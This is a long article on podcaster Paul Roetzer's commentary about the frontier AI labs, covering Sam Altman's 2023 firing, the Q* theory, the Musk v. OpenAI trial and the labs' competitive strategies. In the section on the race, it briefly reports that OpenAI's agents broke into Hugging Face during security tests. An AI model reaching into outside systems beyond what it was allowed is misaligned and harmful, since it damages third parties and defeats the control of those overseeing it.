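# Paul Roetzer on the frontier AI labs, their leaders and their strategies

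## Who Paul Roetzer is and how he follows the AI labs

Paul Roetzer is a marketing entrepreneur and podcast host who lives in Cleveland, Ohio. He runs SmarterX, a company that teaches business people about artificial intelligence, and each week he and his colleague Mike Kaput discuss AI news on The Artificial Intelligence Show. Much of that news comes from a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Roetzer reads what the labs and their leaders publish, follows the reporters who cover them, and tells an audience of marketers and managers what he thinks is happening. He doesn't work for any of the labs or do AI research.

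### From public relations to AI

Roetzer studied journalism at Ohio University and went into public relations. In 2005 he opened PR 20/20, a Cleveland agency that the university publication Ohio Today (2016) described as "inbound". Inbound marketing draws customers in with useful articles and classes instead of interrupting them with ads. The agency was the first partner of the marketing software company HubSpot, according to his official biography, Marketing AI Institute's *Paul Roetzer*. He wrote two books on the marketing business, in 2012 and 2014, and sold the agency in 2021, according to Enrollify's *Paul Roetzer*.

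AI was a sideline for Roetzer at first. On The Artificial Intelligence Show in August 2026, he said that he began working on it in 2011, that he and Kaput did a research project on AI in 2014 for his second book, and that they created Marketing AI Institute in 2015. The company's own pages give its start as 2016, when it was a blog. On either date, he was writing about AI for marketers some six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When a listener is shocked by a new development, he tends to reply that he and Kaput were reading the early research on language models in 2018 and already wondering what would happen if it worked. That recollection is weaker evidence of foresight than a dated forecast would be.

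SmarterX began in 2022 as the Institute's consulting arm and became a separate company in 2024. It is now the parent of the Institute, the podcast and an online school called AI Academy, according to SmarterX's *Accelerate AI Literacy and Transformation*. Kaput is SmarterX's chief content officer and wrote *Marketing Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Roetzer. SmarterX reports that its revenue grew 1,133% from 2022 to 2025, placing it 301st on the 2026 Inc. 5000, a ranking of fast-growing private American companies. The percentage doesn't show how large its revenue was in 2022, but ChatGPT came out that year, and the growth seems clearly connected to it.

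SmarterX calls itself an "AI research and education firm". It studies AI's effects on work, education, industries and the economy, and does not train frontier models.

### The show and its listeners

The podcast started in 2021 as The Marketing AI Show. It dropped that name between November 2023 and June 2024, by which time the hosts were covering much more than marketing. The main edition comes out on Tuesdays, with three long items and several short ones. Metacast's *The Artificial Intelligence Show*, a podcast directory's listing, lists most of the 2026 news editions at 75 to 105 minutes. A second series, AI Answers, takes questions from the company's free classes, and an occasional one, The Road to AGI, looks further ahead. Episode 255 appeared on 1 December 2026.

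SmarterX's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* gives the intended audience as business leaders, marketers, technologists and professionals generally. It puts the number of people using the company's courses, events and resources at more than 100,000, but this is the company's own count of customers and visitors, so the number of listeners remains unclear.

The weekly polls on The Artificial Intelligence Show give a rough idea of its audience. In the August 2026 episode *OpenAI Pauses Some AI Training, Anthropic Controversy*, Roetzer reported that 18% of 206 respondents said their organisation was aggressively deploying AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He guessed that the figure was under 3% among the companies he visits, and said his audience was more "AI forward" than most. He had also begun to promote the poll outside the show, so some respondents may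 not have been listeners. An earlier poll that month asked whether people supported deliberately pacing frontier AI, and the answers were almost evenly split. The samples are small and self-selected, but they suggest that the audience is keener on AI than the average office and divided on whether the labs should slow down.

### The labs, their leaders and AGI

In The Artificial Intelligence Show's *OpenAI’s Ex-Board Strikes Back, AI Job Fears, and Big Updates*, from June 2024, Roetzer named four companies with the money and ambition to build frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. "Trust them or don't trust them. It's who we've got," he said. Elon Musk's xAI has since joined the group. When Roetzer considered in August 2026 which AI leader might yet win over the public, he went through the heads of all five labs:

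- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive is Sam Altman, one of the people who founded it in 2015.
- Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models; Koray Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026, when Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude and has Dario Amodei as its chief executive.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops its models under its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.
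- xAI is Musk's lab, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

All five talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Roetzer thought this definition important enough to read out twice in one episode. The test is economic, so a system passes by doing most of the work people get paid for, regardless of what happens inside it.

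Other people define AGI differently. Roetzer has quoted a May 2026 Axios report that Hassabis expected AGI as soon as 2030 and took the term to mean machines about as intelligent as humans. He has also quoted Ross Andersen's 2023 article on Altman in *The Atlantic*, which compares AGI to a typical college graduate. A system might match a graduate in conversation and still be unable to do most jobs, so a listener learns little from a predicted date for AGI unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

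### How he follows them

Roetzer described his method in unusual detail in episode 73 of The Marketing AI Show, *OpenAI Fires Sam Altman*. He recorded it alone on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He said journalism school had trained him to find and verify factual sources. He keeps a list of journalists and AI insiders on X whom he has already vetted, and he sets alerts to see their posts immediately instead of waiting for newspaper articles. The alert about Altman reached him on a plane taxiing for take-off in Chicago. He advised listeners to build a similar list for any subject they care about, such as politics or investing.

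Then he reads documents aloud, often at length. In that episode he read from the board's announcement and from the charter, stopping to explain what a fiduciary duty is. This may be the most useful thing he does for a business audience, because few marketing managers would have looked up OpenAI's charter themselves. Roetzer supposed, probably rightly, that most people didn't know a nonprofit governed the company.

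He does the same with individuals' words. In August 2026 he read out comments by lab employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,300 AI lab leaders and researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. He said he chose these comments because they came from people "who are seeing the stuff we are not seeing". In a November 2023 LinkedIn post, he similarly wrote that Altman "tends to tweet things he already knows to be true", having seen technology that the public has not.

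Much of Roetzer's commentary rests on this assumption, which is only partly reliable. People inside a lab do see its models months before anyone else, but a chief executive also has investors to reassure and a product to sell, and he chooses what to post. Roetzer cannot check a post against an unreleased model, but he can compare it with what the same person has said before. He estimates that he has listened to more than 100 interviews with Hassabis.

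In June 2026, after some of those interviews and a book about DeepMind, he told listeners that Hassabis might leave if Google no longer seemed the best place for his research. When Google announced Hassabis's change of role in August, Roetzer read out his words from the June episode and said they were based on "vibes". The hunch was about half right, since Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day but stayed on as its chair. To explain the timing, Roetzer suggested that Google had held back the departure of Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, until it could present both moves as one plan. The *Financial Times* partly supported this, citing sources who said the transition had been in preparation for several months. The rest was inference about motives, which he marked with phrases such as "it seems like".

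This fits a little awkwardly with the rule he announced in 2023. "I had zero interest in getting involved in the speculation," he said then of the first evening after Altman's dismissal, adding that he knew no more than anybody else. He kept to that rule on the question of why the board had acted, but it doesn't describe the show as a whole. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Roetzer guessed, and said he was guessing, that other labs, Anthropic above all, were probably doing something similar without announcing it, and that the labs' leaders were talking behind the scenes. Probably no weekly commentator could avoid guessing entirely. The rule is better understood as applying to breaking news, when only the people involved have the facts.

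Roetzer has first-hand evidence about the labs' customers. He spends much of his time inside large companies, and that August he said he had met hundreds of executives in the previous six months. In his experience, most big firms were still working out how to use AI as an assistant and had hardly begun to think about agents. He may well know things about these customers that the labs do not. He learns about the labs themselves by reading, as his listeners do, though he reads much more diligently.

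### Who pays for it

The free podcast leads listeners to paid products, applying the inbound marketing method from Roetzer's agency days to AI. Listeners can take a free introductory class, then buy a twelve-month AI Academy membership or a ticket to MAICON, the company's annual conference in Cleveland. More than 40,000 people had attended such classes by September 2025. Companies can also hire Roetzer himself. SmarterX lists his keynote speeches at $60,000 and up, plus travel, and half-day workshops from $75,000.

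Outside sponsors pay for part of the output. Akkio, which sells AI data analysis to marketing agencies, sponsored the episode on Altman's dismissal. Marketing AI Institute's *Become a Next-Gen Marketer* also mentions partnerships with "top AI-first companies". Google Cloud is the most relevant sponsor here because it belongs to the same company as Google DeepMind. In The Artificial Intelligence Show's *AI Answers*, from September 2025, Roetzer thanked Google Cloud as presenting partner of that question-and-answer series and said it was also the partner for the monthly free classes, a collection of AI guides and his company's marketing AI industry council. Google Cloud was still sponsoring the series in January 2026, and an episode from March 2026 also carried its advertising text.

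The evidence is mixed on whether Google's sponsorship has made Roetzer kinder to the company. In the sponsored episode he recommended Google's training videos and told beginners to choose either ChatGPT or Gemini, but that is ordinary advice, and he named the competitor's product first. In August 2026 he said on the weekly news show that Google's models had "basically fallen off the top of the charts". He added that his own firm pays for Google's office software with Gemini built in, yet used Claude Code or ChatGPT for advanced work nine times out of ten. He discloses the sponsorship on air.

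Roetzer also has a larger interest, easier to overlook because no sponsor is involved, in that he sells preparation for a great upheaval. SmarterX tells visitors that every business will be "AI native, AI emergent, or obsolete", and one of his keynotes sets out a possible timeline to AGI. Demand for that keynote would presumably fall if the labs' boldest forecasts came to look foolish. This does not make him insincere, since he was working on the subject long before it paid this well, but his incentives match the labs' on the questions of how much AI will change and how soon.

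As for investments, a search found no shareholdings that Roetzer has disclosed.

### A caution about the transcripts

The show's transcripts don't always record Roetzer's words accurately. They are produced by software called Descript and, according to a notice on the episode pages, nobody has edited them. The worst errors are in names. The transcript of Episode 73 has "Yann LeCun" where Roetzer means Jan Leike. This error matters because LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a well-known sceptic about AI doom, while Leike helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Elsewhere, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appears as "Jako Pache", and Kaput appears in one introduction as "Mike, put".

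Transcription errors sometimes change the meaning. In the transcript of the June 2024 episode, Roetzer calls Altman "aggressive with a long history of failure", and deal making and big bets follow in a separate sentence. Just before this, he calls Altman a shrewd investor. Most likely, "failure" is a stray word and Roetzer meant a long history of deal making. If so, quoting the phrase as transcribed would nearly reverse his meaning.

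His habit of reading aloud adds another difficulty. He interrupts the text with his own remarks, and the software often fails to show where the quotation ends, so sentences from *The Atlantic* can easily be mistaken for Roetzer's. The written summaries at the top of the episode pages are tidy and quotable, but the company wrote them, and he may never have said a verdict that appears only there.

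## The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Wednesday he had an agreement to return. Roetzer recorded his solo episode on the Monday in between, when Altman seemed to be joining Microsoft. Roetzer's account of OpenAI's governance has held up well, but his theory of why the board acted has not, and he returned to it long after better evidence had come out.

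### Five days in November

The board announced on Friday afternoon that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, quit that evening in protest. According to The Marketing AI Show, talks to reinstate Altman failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Before dawn on Monday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

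More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever was also a director and had helped remove Altman three days earlier, which he now said he deeply regretted.

On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. The formal appointment followed a week later, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Amazon Introduces Q*. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the old board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman still would not say why the old board had dismissed him.

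### The structure Roetzer thought decisive

Roetzer said that on the Friday night he had felt sure that OpenAI's structure and charter would be part of the story, that AGI would be at the centre of it, and that Microsoft would not accept losing a $10 billion investment. Much of the episode was about the structure and charter.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than donors would give, so in March 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Everyone who put in money or held a stake signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake,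 and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman owned no shares directly.

In November 2023 the board consisted of three OpenAI employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outside directors (D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft had no seat, although Roetzer put its total commitment at about $13 billion, much of it in computing time not yet provided.

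Roetzer also dwelt on a clause about AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had attained it, and the licences held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, covered only technology that fell short of it. If the board judged GPT-5 to be AGI, he explained, Microsoft's rights would stop at GPT-4. The clause survived until 2026, when a rewritten partnership removed it, as The Artificial Intelligence Show covered in *Musk v. OpenAI Trial Begins, OpenAI-Microsoft Partnership, Big Tech Earnings* (2026).

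According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Roetzer asked listeners to let that sink in. Those who had heard his reading of the charter could see how a director might say it, though it would otherwise have sounded mad.

But the structure explains only how four people could remove Altman, not what he had done. Roetzer treated the two questions as one, partly because he loosely paraphrased the mission as basically to protect humanity from AGI. The charter's wording is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Directors with that duty might well dismiss a chief executive over an alarming discovery, but they might also do it because they had stopped believing what he told them, which is much closer to the reason the board gave in its announcement.

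### Eight closing points

Roetzer ended The Marketing AI Show episode with eight quick thoughts about what would follow.

| Roetzer on 20 November 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI as people knew it was "likely done" | Wrong. Altman was back within days, with most of the staff. |
| Customers would look to Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Amazon | The crisis ended before most customers had to choose. By June 2024 the accounting and consulting firm PwC was OpenAI's largest customer. |
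| Advocates of open-source AI had gained a great argument against a few closed companies | A fair point, and Altman's return did not answer it. The closed labs stayed in charge all the same. |
| Elon Musk would reappear | Right. He sued OpenAI in early 2024. |
| Anthropic would play some role | Vague, but right. The press reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger, and two senior OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, moved there in 2024. |
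| Talent would disperse and speed up the race | Early. Most people stayed that week, and several leaders left over the following year. |
| The government would react, and soon | Congress passed no law on how AI labs govern themselves. Britain's competition regulator began looking at Microsoft's ties to OpenAI that December. |
| The key question was what Altman had seen "in that room" | OpenAI had made progress on reasoning, but the directors' own accounts give another reason for the firing. |

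Roetzer's first forecast failed badly. He had reasoned that OpenAI would shrink to a research lab without its staff and Microsoft's computing power, though he allowed for "some dramatic twist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and reported that it was heading for one of the largest stock market listings in history. Roetzer already had evidence that a twist was possible. The employees' letter demanded Altman's return and made a threat that would have emptied the company if carried out, and Roetzer himself said he wouldn't bet on Shear lasting through his thirty-day plan. It seems he treated Nadella's announcement as final when it was still a bargaining position.

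Roetzer's clearest success was predicting that Musk might reappear, though he got the reason wrong. He thought Musk might return because OpenAI was about to become the nonprofit Musk had originally paid for, but Musk sued because it had kept its profit-making arm. Marketing AI Institute covered the first lawsuit in *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI* and noted in *OpenAI’s Secret Project “Strawberry” Mystery Grows* that Musk had revived it by August 2024.

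### Q* and the breakthrough theory

The eighth point became a full theory a week later, in episode 74. Kaput wrote in an article about it for Marketing AI Institute that the firing might have to do with a "huge, scary AI discovery".

The theory began with a remark Altman made at a business summit on 16 November, the day before the board fired him. He said he had been in the room in the previous couple of weeks when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". Reuters then reported that several staff had warned the board before the firing about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The Information, a technology news site, described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that solved mathematical problems it had not seen before. Sutskever had led the work, and an internal demonstration had alarmed some safety researchers.

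Roetzer also noted that OpenAI had announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, on 5 July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, and that Noam Brown said the next day that he was joining OpenAI. At Meta, Brown had built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, partly by letting them compute for longer before each move. He wanted to make such methods work generally.

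Roetzer did not believe that this was a coincidence. He argued that Brown would not have left Meta "unless he knew OpenAI was working on this stuff". He inferred that the breakthrough had probably come earlier in 2023 and had led OpenAI to create the superalignment team. In his account, Altman and Brockman knew about the breakthrough and pressed on, perhaps building parts of it into GPT-5, and Sutskever turned against them because the results of his own research frightened him.

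The claim about how Q* worked held up much better than the claim about why Altman lost his job.

#### How Q* worked

Roetzer thought that the technique was test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering a question. "If you give it more time to think," he said, it seems to reason better. In July 2024, according to Marketing AI Institute, he suggested that an OpenAI project code-named "Strawberry" might be a continuation of Q*. OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 that September. The model uses test-time compute to work through a long chain of intermediate steps, try different strategies and correct its mistakes before it replies. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI o1, Google's Insane NotebookLM Update, MAICON 2024 & OpenAI's $150B Valuation* (2024) reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

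Roetzer deserves some credit for picking out the right idea during a week of heavy speculation and explaining it to marketers ten months before they could use it, but the idea wasn't his. People were already suggesting that Sutskever's team was giving models more time to respond. Yann LeCun had also guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning, and had added that nearly every top lab was working on the same thing. His post, which Kaput's article quotes, opened by asking people to ignore the "deluge of complete nonsense about Q*".

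The summer part of the story looks weaker. When o1 came out, Brown wrote that he had not led the project and that the research "really started taking off" in October 2023, so that breakthrough cannot have caused OpenAI to set up the superalignment team in July. Some smaller result might have come first, but it isn't needed to explain the team. When OpenAI announced the team, it said that existing methods rely on people to supervise AI and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

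#### Why the board acted

Brown's date did fit the other half of the theory, since October 2023 was the month before the firing. Roetzer noticed this at once. In September 2024 he said one possible implication of Brown's post was that Altman could have been approving work on the new capability and that Sutskever may have told the board it was moving too fast. This idea rested on the timing, and by then three accounts conflicted with it.

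The earliest was Shear's, which Roetzer had read aloud on 20 November 2023. Shear wrote that he had looked into the reasons before taking the job, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". Roetzer gave this no weight. He moved on to the employees' letter and a few minutes later asked what Altman had witnessed in that room. Shear had heard mainly the directors' side and had nervous staff and customers to calm, so his word alone could not settle the question, but his was the only statement about motive from someone who had asked the board.

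The second came from WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the independent review promised when Altman returned. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development. This finding comes close to directly contradicting the Q* theory. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never released the full report, and the company was reviewing its own chief executive, so one might reasonably want a witness with no wish to protect him.

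That witness was Toner, who accused Altman on The TED AI Show in May 2024 of withholding information from the directors and in some cases "outright lying" to them. According to Kaput's summary of the interview, she said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misled it about the company's formal safety processes. She said Altman always had an innocent explanation for any single case, but after years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe him.

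Toner's account includes safety concerns, so Roetzer was not entirely wrong in December 2023 when he attributed Sutskever's role in the firing to them. A director who cares about safety has good reason to object to being misled about safety checks. Unlike the Q* theory, that complaint doesn't depend on a secret discovery.

### Altman's ambition and a restrictive board

Toner's interview prompted Roetzer to offer a different explanation in June 2024, in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Ex-Board Strikes Back, AI Job Fears*. When he heard that the board had not known about ChatGPT, he first thought this explained the firing. He reconsidered because OpenAI's leaders had expected little from ChatGPT and it ran on a model the board already knew about, so the leaders may have seen nothing to report. Altman had said much the same in an interview the week before.

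That is a decent answer to one of Toner's examples, but Roetzer didn't try to answer those about the startup fund or the safety processes. He said "we have no idea" what was happening between Altman and the board, although one of the directors had just described it in public.

Roetzer pointed instead to Altman's character, describing him as "wildly ambitious", a shrewd investor and an aggressive dealmaker who was never going to be comfortable under a board designed to put safety ahead of growth. Nobody who set up the nonprofit in 2015 had foreseen ChatGPT, or even the technology behind it. Roetzer thought that by late 2023 Altman had come to regret the structure and was probably doing everything he could to speed up research, products and revenue within it.

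His evidence came from a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's investments. Altman owned 7.6% of Reddit, a stake worth $754 million, and Reddit's shares had jumped when it announced a partnership with OpenAI. He also held 15% of Humane, a maker of wearable AI devices that used OpenAI's technology. The newspaper reported that some of the directors who removed him felt he told them so little about his holdings that they could not work out how he might profit from OpenAI's deals.

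Roetzer said that he wasn't "in any way absolving him", and that Altman might have done what the former directors claimed. But his explanation is gentler on Altman than theirs, because a clash between an ambitious founder and a cautious board is nobody's fault in particular, whereas the directors accused Altman of concealing a conflict of interest. The *Journal*'s reporting supports Toner's complaint about candour at least as well as it supports Roetzer's explanation based on temperament.

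It did give Roetzer a good forecast. He expected Altman to be much less restricted and OpenAI to put growth and faster development ahead of everything else. In one week of September 2024, Marketing AI Institute covered both Murati's departure and OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. OpenAI later dropped that plan in its original form, but in October 2025 it replaced its capped-profit structure with conventional shares, under a nonprofit foundation.

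The new explanation did not replace the old one. Roetzer returned to Q* when OpenAI released o1, three months after this episode and six months after WilmerHale's findings.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose by adding a for-profit arm, and he wanted Altman removed. OpenAI replied that Musk had known of the plans all along. Roetzer had not expected a trial, because everyone involved had too much to lose from the documents. On 9 May, he said on The Artificial Intelligence Show that the evidence was far beyond anything he had thought would come out.

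Murati testified by video. When she was asked whether she had found Altman truthful in the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She said that he had undermined her, set executives against one another, and told different people opposite things. She also said that he had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board.

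Roetzer pointed out that press articles at the time had reported "all of this" and that OpenAI had denied it. He named neither the articles nor the denials, so his charge against OpenAI rests on his memory. He was right on the substance, because a senior executive had now described under oath much the same conduct that Toner had described in 2024, and that conduct did not involve Q*. Sutskever's deposition in the case, which Metacast lists among the topics of episode 179, is consistent with this account. Sutskever, who in Roetzer's theory was the scientist alarmed by a discovery, had sent the directors a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

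Murati played a larger part in the firing than the public had known. At the board's request, she had collected information about Altman's management and written a long memo. After the dismissal she pressed the directors for their reasons, and they replied that lawyers had advised them to say no more. She began to suspect a crime or a threat to national security. Roetzer thought she had failed to connect the firing with her own memo. Toner judged her more harshly, testifying that Murati had been "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered, and had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising "that she was the wind".

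Roetzer repeated both accounts, one of ignorance and one of reluctance, without choosing between them. He also read out text messages that complicate the account of ignorance. On 19 November Murati told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. They may have refused to explain on Friday and relented by Sunday, but she had heard their case before she signed the employees' letter, which complained that the board had never supplied written evidence. Roetzer relied mostly on a *New York Times* reporter's posts from the courtroom, which included the striking lines but little of the testimony around them.

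The trial also cast doubt on the nonprofit board's independence in earlier years. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020, has four children with Musk and, by Roetzer's account, had not told Altman or Brockman of the connection until a news report exposed it in 2022. Roetzer called her "basically a plant". She testified that she had acted as an intermediary between Musk and OpenAI's leaders.

Roetzer also drew a quick conclusion from Microsoft's internal emails. In January 2018, Microsoft executive Kevin Scott worried that OpenAI would go to Amazon "in a huff" and disparage Microsoft on the way out, and Roetzer concluded that Microsoft had more or less invested to avoid this. But the same emails show that Scott warmed to OpenAI later, when it moved from playing video games to working with language and he feared falling behind Google. Microsoft announced its initial $1 billion investment a month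 after he said so.

On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. Because the suit was late, the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Altman had deceived anyone. They had heard more than 20 witnesses over three weeks, according to The Ringer (2026), and some had called Altman dishonest.

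## The race between the labs

In the June 2024 episode where he attributed Altman's dismissal to temperament, Roetzer also explained why he expected the labs to keep racing. Kaput asked how confident he was that OpenAI would bring in the next wave of powerful AI safely. "I have no idea," Roetzer replied, and then discussed the position all the labs were in.

### "Until someone steps in and stops it"

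Roetzer said on The Artificial Intelligence Show that only a few companies have the resources to build frontier models, and all of them have the ambition. He said they will set up safety committees and study how their models work inside, but because they operate in a capitalist society, they will keep building the most powerful models they can "until someone steps in and stops it". He said the public has "no choice but to trust these companies right now".

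The group has stayed small. Roetzer's full answer also named xAI, which had just raised $6 billion. Nearly two years later, The Artificial Intelligence Show's *The Great AI Rivalry and the Future of the Global Economy* (2026) opened with the line "these five companies are going to decide everything". That is too strong, because it leaves out the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which closed a funding round of more than $7 billion in June 2026, and Microsoft, which launched seven models of its own that month. Both can take customers from the five without having the best model in the world.

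Roetzer dismissed the safety committee OpenAI had just announced, which included Altman. He said OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team and had to do something to keep regulators away. People inside the labs later described the incentive much as he had. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, said each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text posted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said the company and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

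Even so, OpenAI slowed down on its own in August 2026. During security tests, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company said it was deliberately slowing research to strengthen security and that many teams had paused other work. It also held back a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. By 8 September, The Artificial Intelligence Show was covering GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that a lab can pause alone after a serious security incident, but only briefly.

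The claim of "no choice" is hardest to defend for Roetzer's own audience. A business can pick its supplier, as his firm does, or use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In June 2026 Roetzer expected companies to turn to DeepSeek's models to save money. That month he praised an essay in which Nadella argued that a firm should be able to replace one general model with another without losing the expertise it has built around the first. Roetzer advised companies to test models on their own work and ignore the labs' published scores.

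Still, a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is funding another lab in the same race, and a downloaded model comes from a company that chose to train it. Roetzer was right on the narrower point that buyers, although they can choose a lab, have very little say in whether the labs race.

### Four models that would last

Gavin Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, had earlier forecast that the field would shrink to four models. Roetzer discussed the forecast in The Marketing AI Show's *Massive ChatGPT Reveals at OpenAI Dev Day, Elon Musk’s ChatGPT Competitor*, recorded on 6 November 2023. Baker thought a foundation model, meaning a large general model that can support many products, would quickly lose its value unless its owner had a great deal of human feedback for training and good data that competitors could not get.

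He picked ChatGPT, which had access to Microsoft's data; Gemini, which had Google's; xAI's Grok, which had the posts on X; and Meta's Llama, which companies could download and adapt to their own data. Musk, who had announced Grok that weekend, called the analysis "extremely insightful".

Roetzer called the forecast "a really smart take" and agreed that the market would centralise around a few models. He doubted Baker's claim that ChatGPT would be worth nothing without Microsoft's data, and he expected many specialised models for particular industries. He added the Chinese startup 01.AI as a possible contender. He said companies planning five or ten years ahead should consider the forecast, but that it needn't change anyone's decisions for the next twelve months.

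Baker had left out Anthropic. Roetzer didn't object, although Kaput had compared ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude earlier in the episode. By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI led, Google was trying to close the gap, Meta was trying to catch up in coding, and Musk was renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic's success also weakens Baker's reasoning, because the company had no search engine, social network or office software to supply it with private data. Roetzer was right about the safer part of the forecast, that a few companies would dominate.

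### Five labs, five strategies

Roetzer has changed his mind most often about Google. In November 2023 he expected Gemini to take the lead that autumn. In December 2025, after Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on industry tests and Altman had declared a "code red", he thought Google was winning on almost everything: models, data, infrastructure, distribution and money. On The Artificial Intelligence Show on 22 June 2026, he called Google "very clearly a distant third". He warned that it would lose a great deal of talent if Gemini did not pass its competitors within about three months.

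Jeff Dean and several colleagues left Google in August to found a company. Roetzer believed that Google approved of the new company and was funding it, so their exit is poor evidence that people are leaving Google because it is losing the race.

That August, Roetzer wondered on The Artificial Intelligence Show whether Google needed the best model at all. Google already reaches billions of people through search and its office software, where, as Kaput said, Gemini only has to be good enough. Roetzer thought Google's difficulty was internal, because products, research, safety work and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs all compete for the same computing power. The model rankings had turned over in eight months. Google's chips and distribution change slowly, so a business choosing a supplier for several years would learn more from them than from the rankings.

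Roetzer began his assessment of OpenAI with its reach. At its first developer conference in November 2023, the company announced that it had 100 million weekly users and introduced a way to build custom versions of ChatGPT without writing code. He concluded that many startups no longer had a business, because OpenAI could add what they sold as features of its own products.

By May 2026 OpenAI was moving into consulting as well. It was raising $4 billion for a venture that would install its AI inside companies owned by private equity firms, and Anthropic announced a similar $1.5 billion venture within hours. Roetzer recognised the model from his agency days, when HubSpot told its partners that every dollar of software brought six dollars of services. He thought the labs wanted the services revenue too, and that they could make even more from the pay of office workers whose jobs agents could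 do. His experience gives his view some weight here, though the job losses he expected from these ventures were still a forecast.

Anthropic was absent in 2023 but later made up for it. In June 2024, when Claude became able to operate external software, Roetzer told listeners "don't sleep on the idea of tool use." He called it a key to the next generation of models and said every lab was pursuing it. He was right about its importance, since by 2026 demand for Claude Code, which writes and runs software, exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity.

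Anthropic's emphasis on safety has cost it business. In early 2026 the Trump administration told it to remove all guardrails on Claude for military use, and it refused. The Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI took the contract within hours, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show. The episode illustrates Roetzer's argument from 2024, because the work went ahead with another lab after Anthropic declined it.

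Meta was on Baker's list because Llama was open, and Roetzer added that the company also had plenty of private data. Zuckerberg began to hedge in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A year later he again argued for wide access in an article on who would get to use superintelligence. In response, Roetzer pointed out that Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

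Roetzer said in November 2023 that xAI was not yet a serious competitor. By the company's own tests, Grok was about as good as the model behind the original ChatGPT, and two months of training had left no time for proper safety testing. He thought Musk needed another foundation model even though the world didn't. Musk had paid $44 billion for Twitter, now X, which had recently been valued at $19 billion, and Roetzer thought the fastest way to raise its value was to use its posts as data for AI. This helps explain why Musk merged X into xAI in March 2025 and sold the combined company to SpaceX the following February.

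### SpaceX rents its computers to Anthropic

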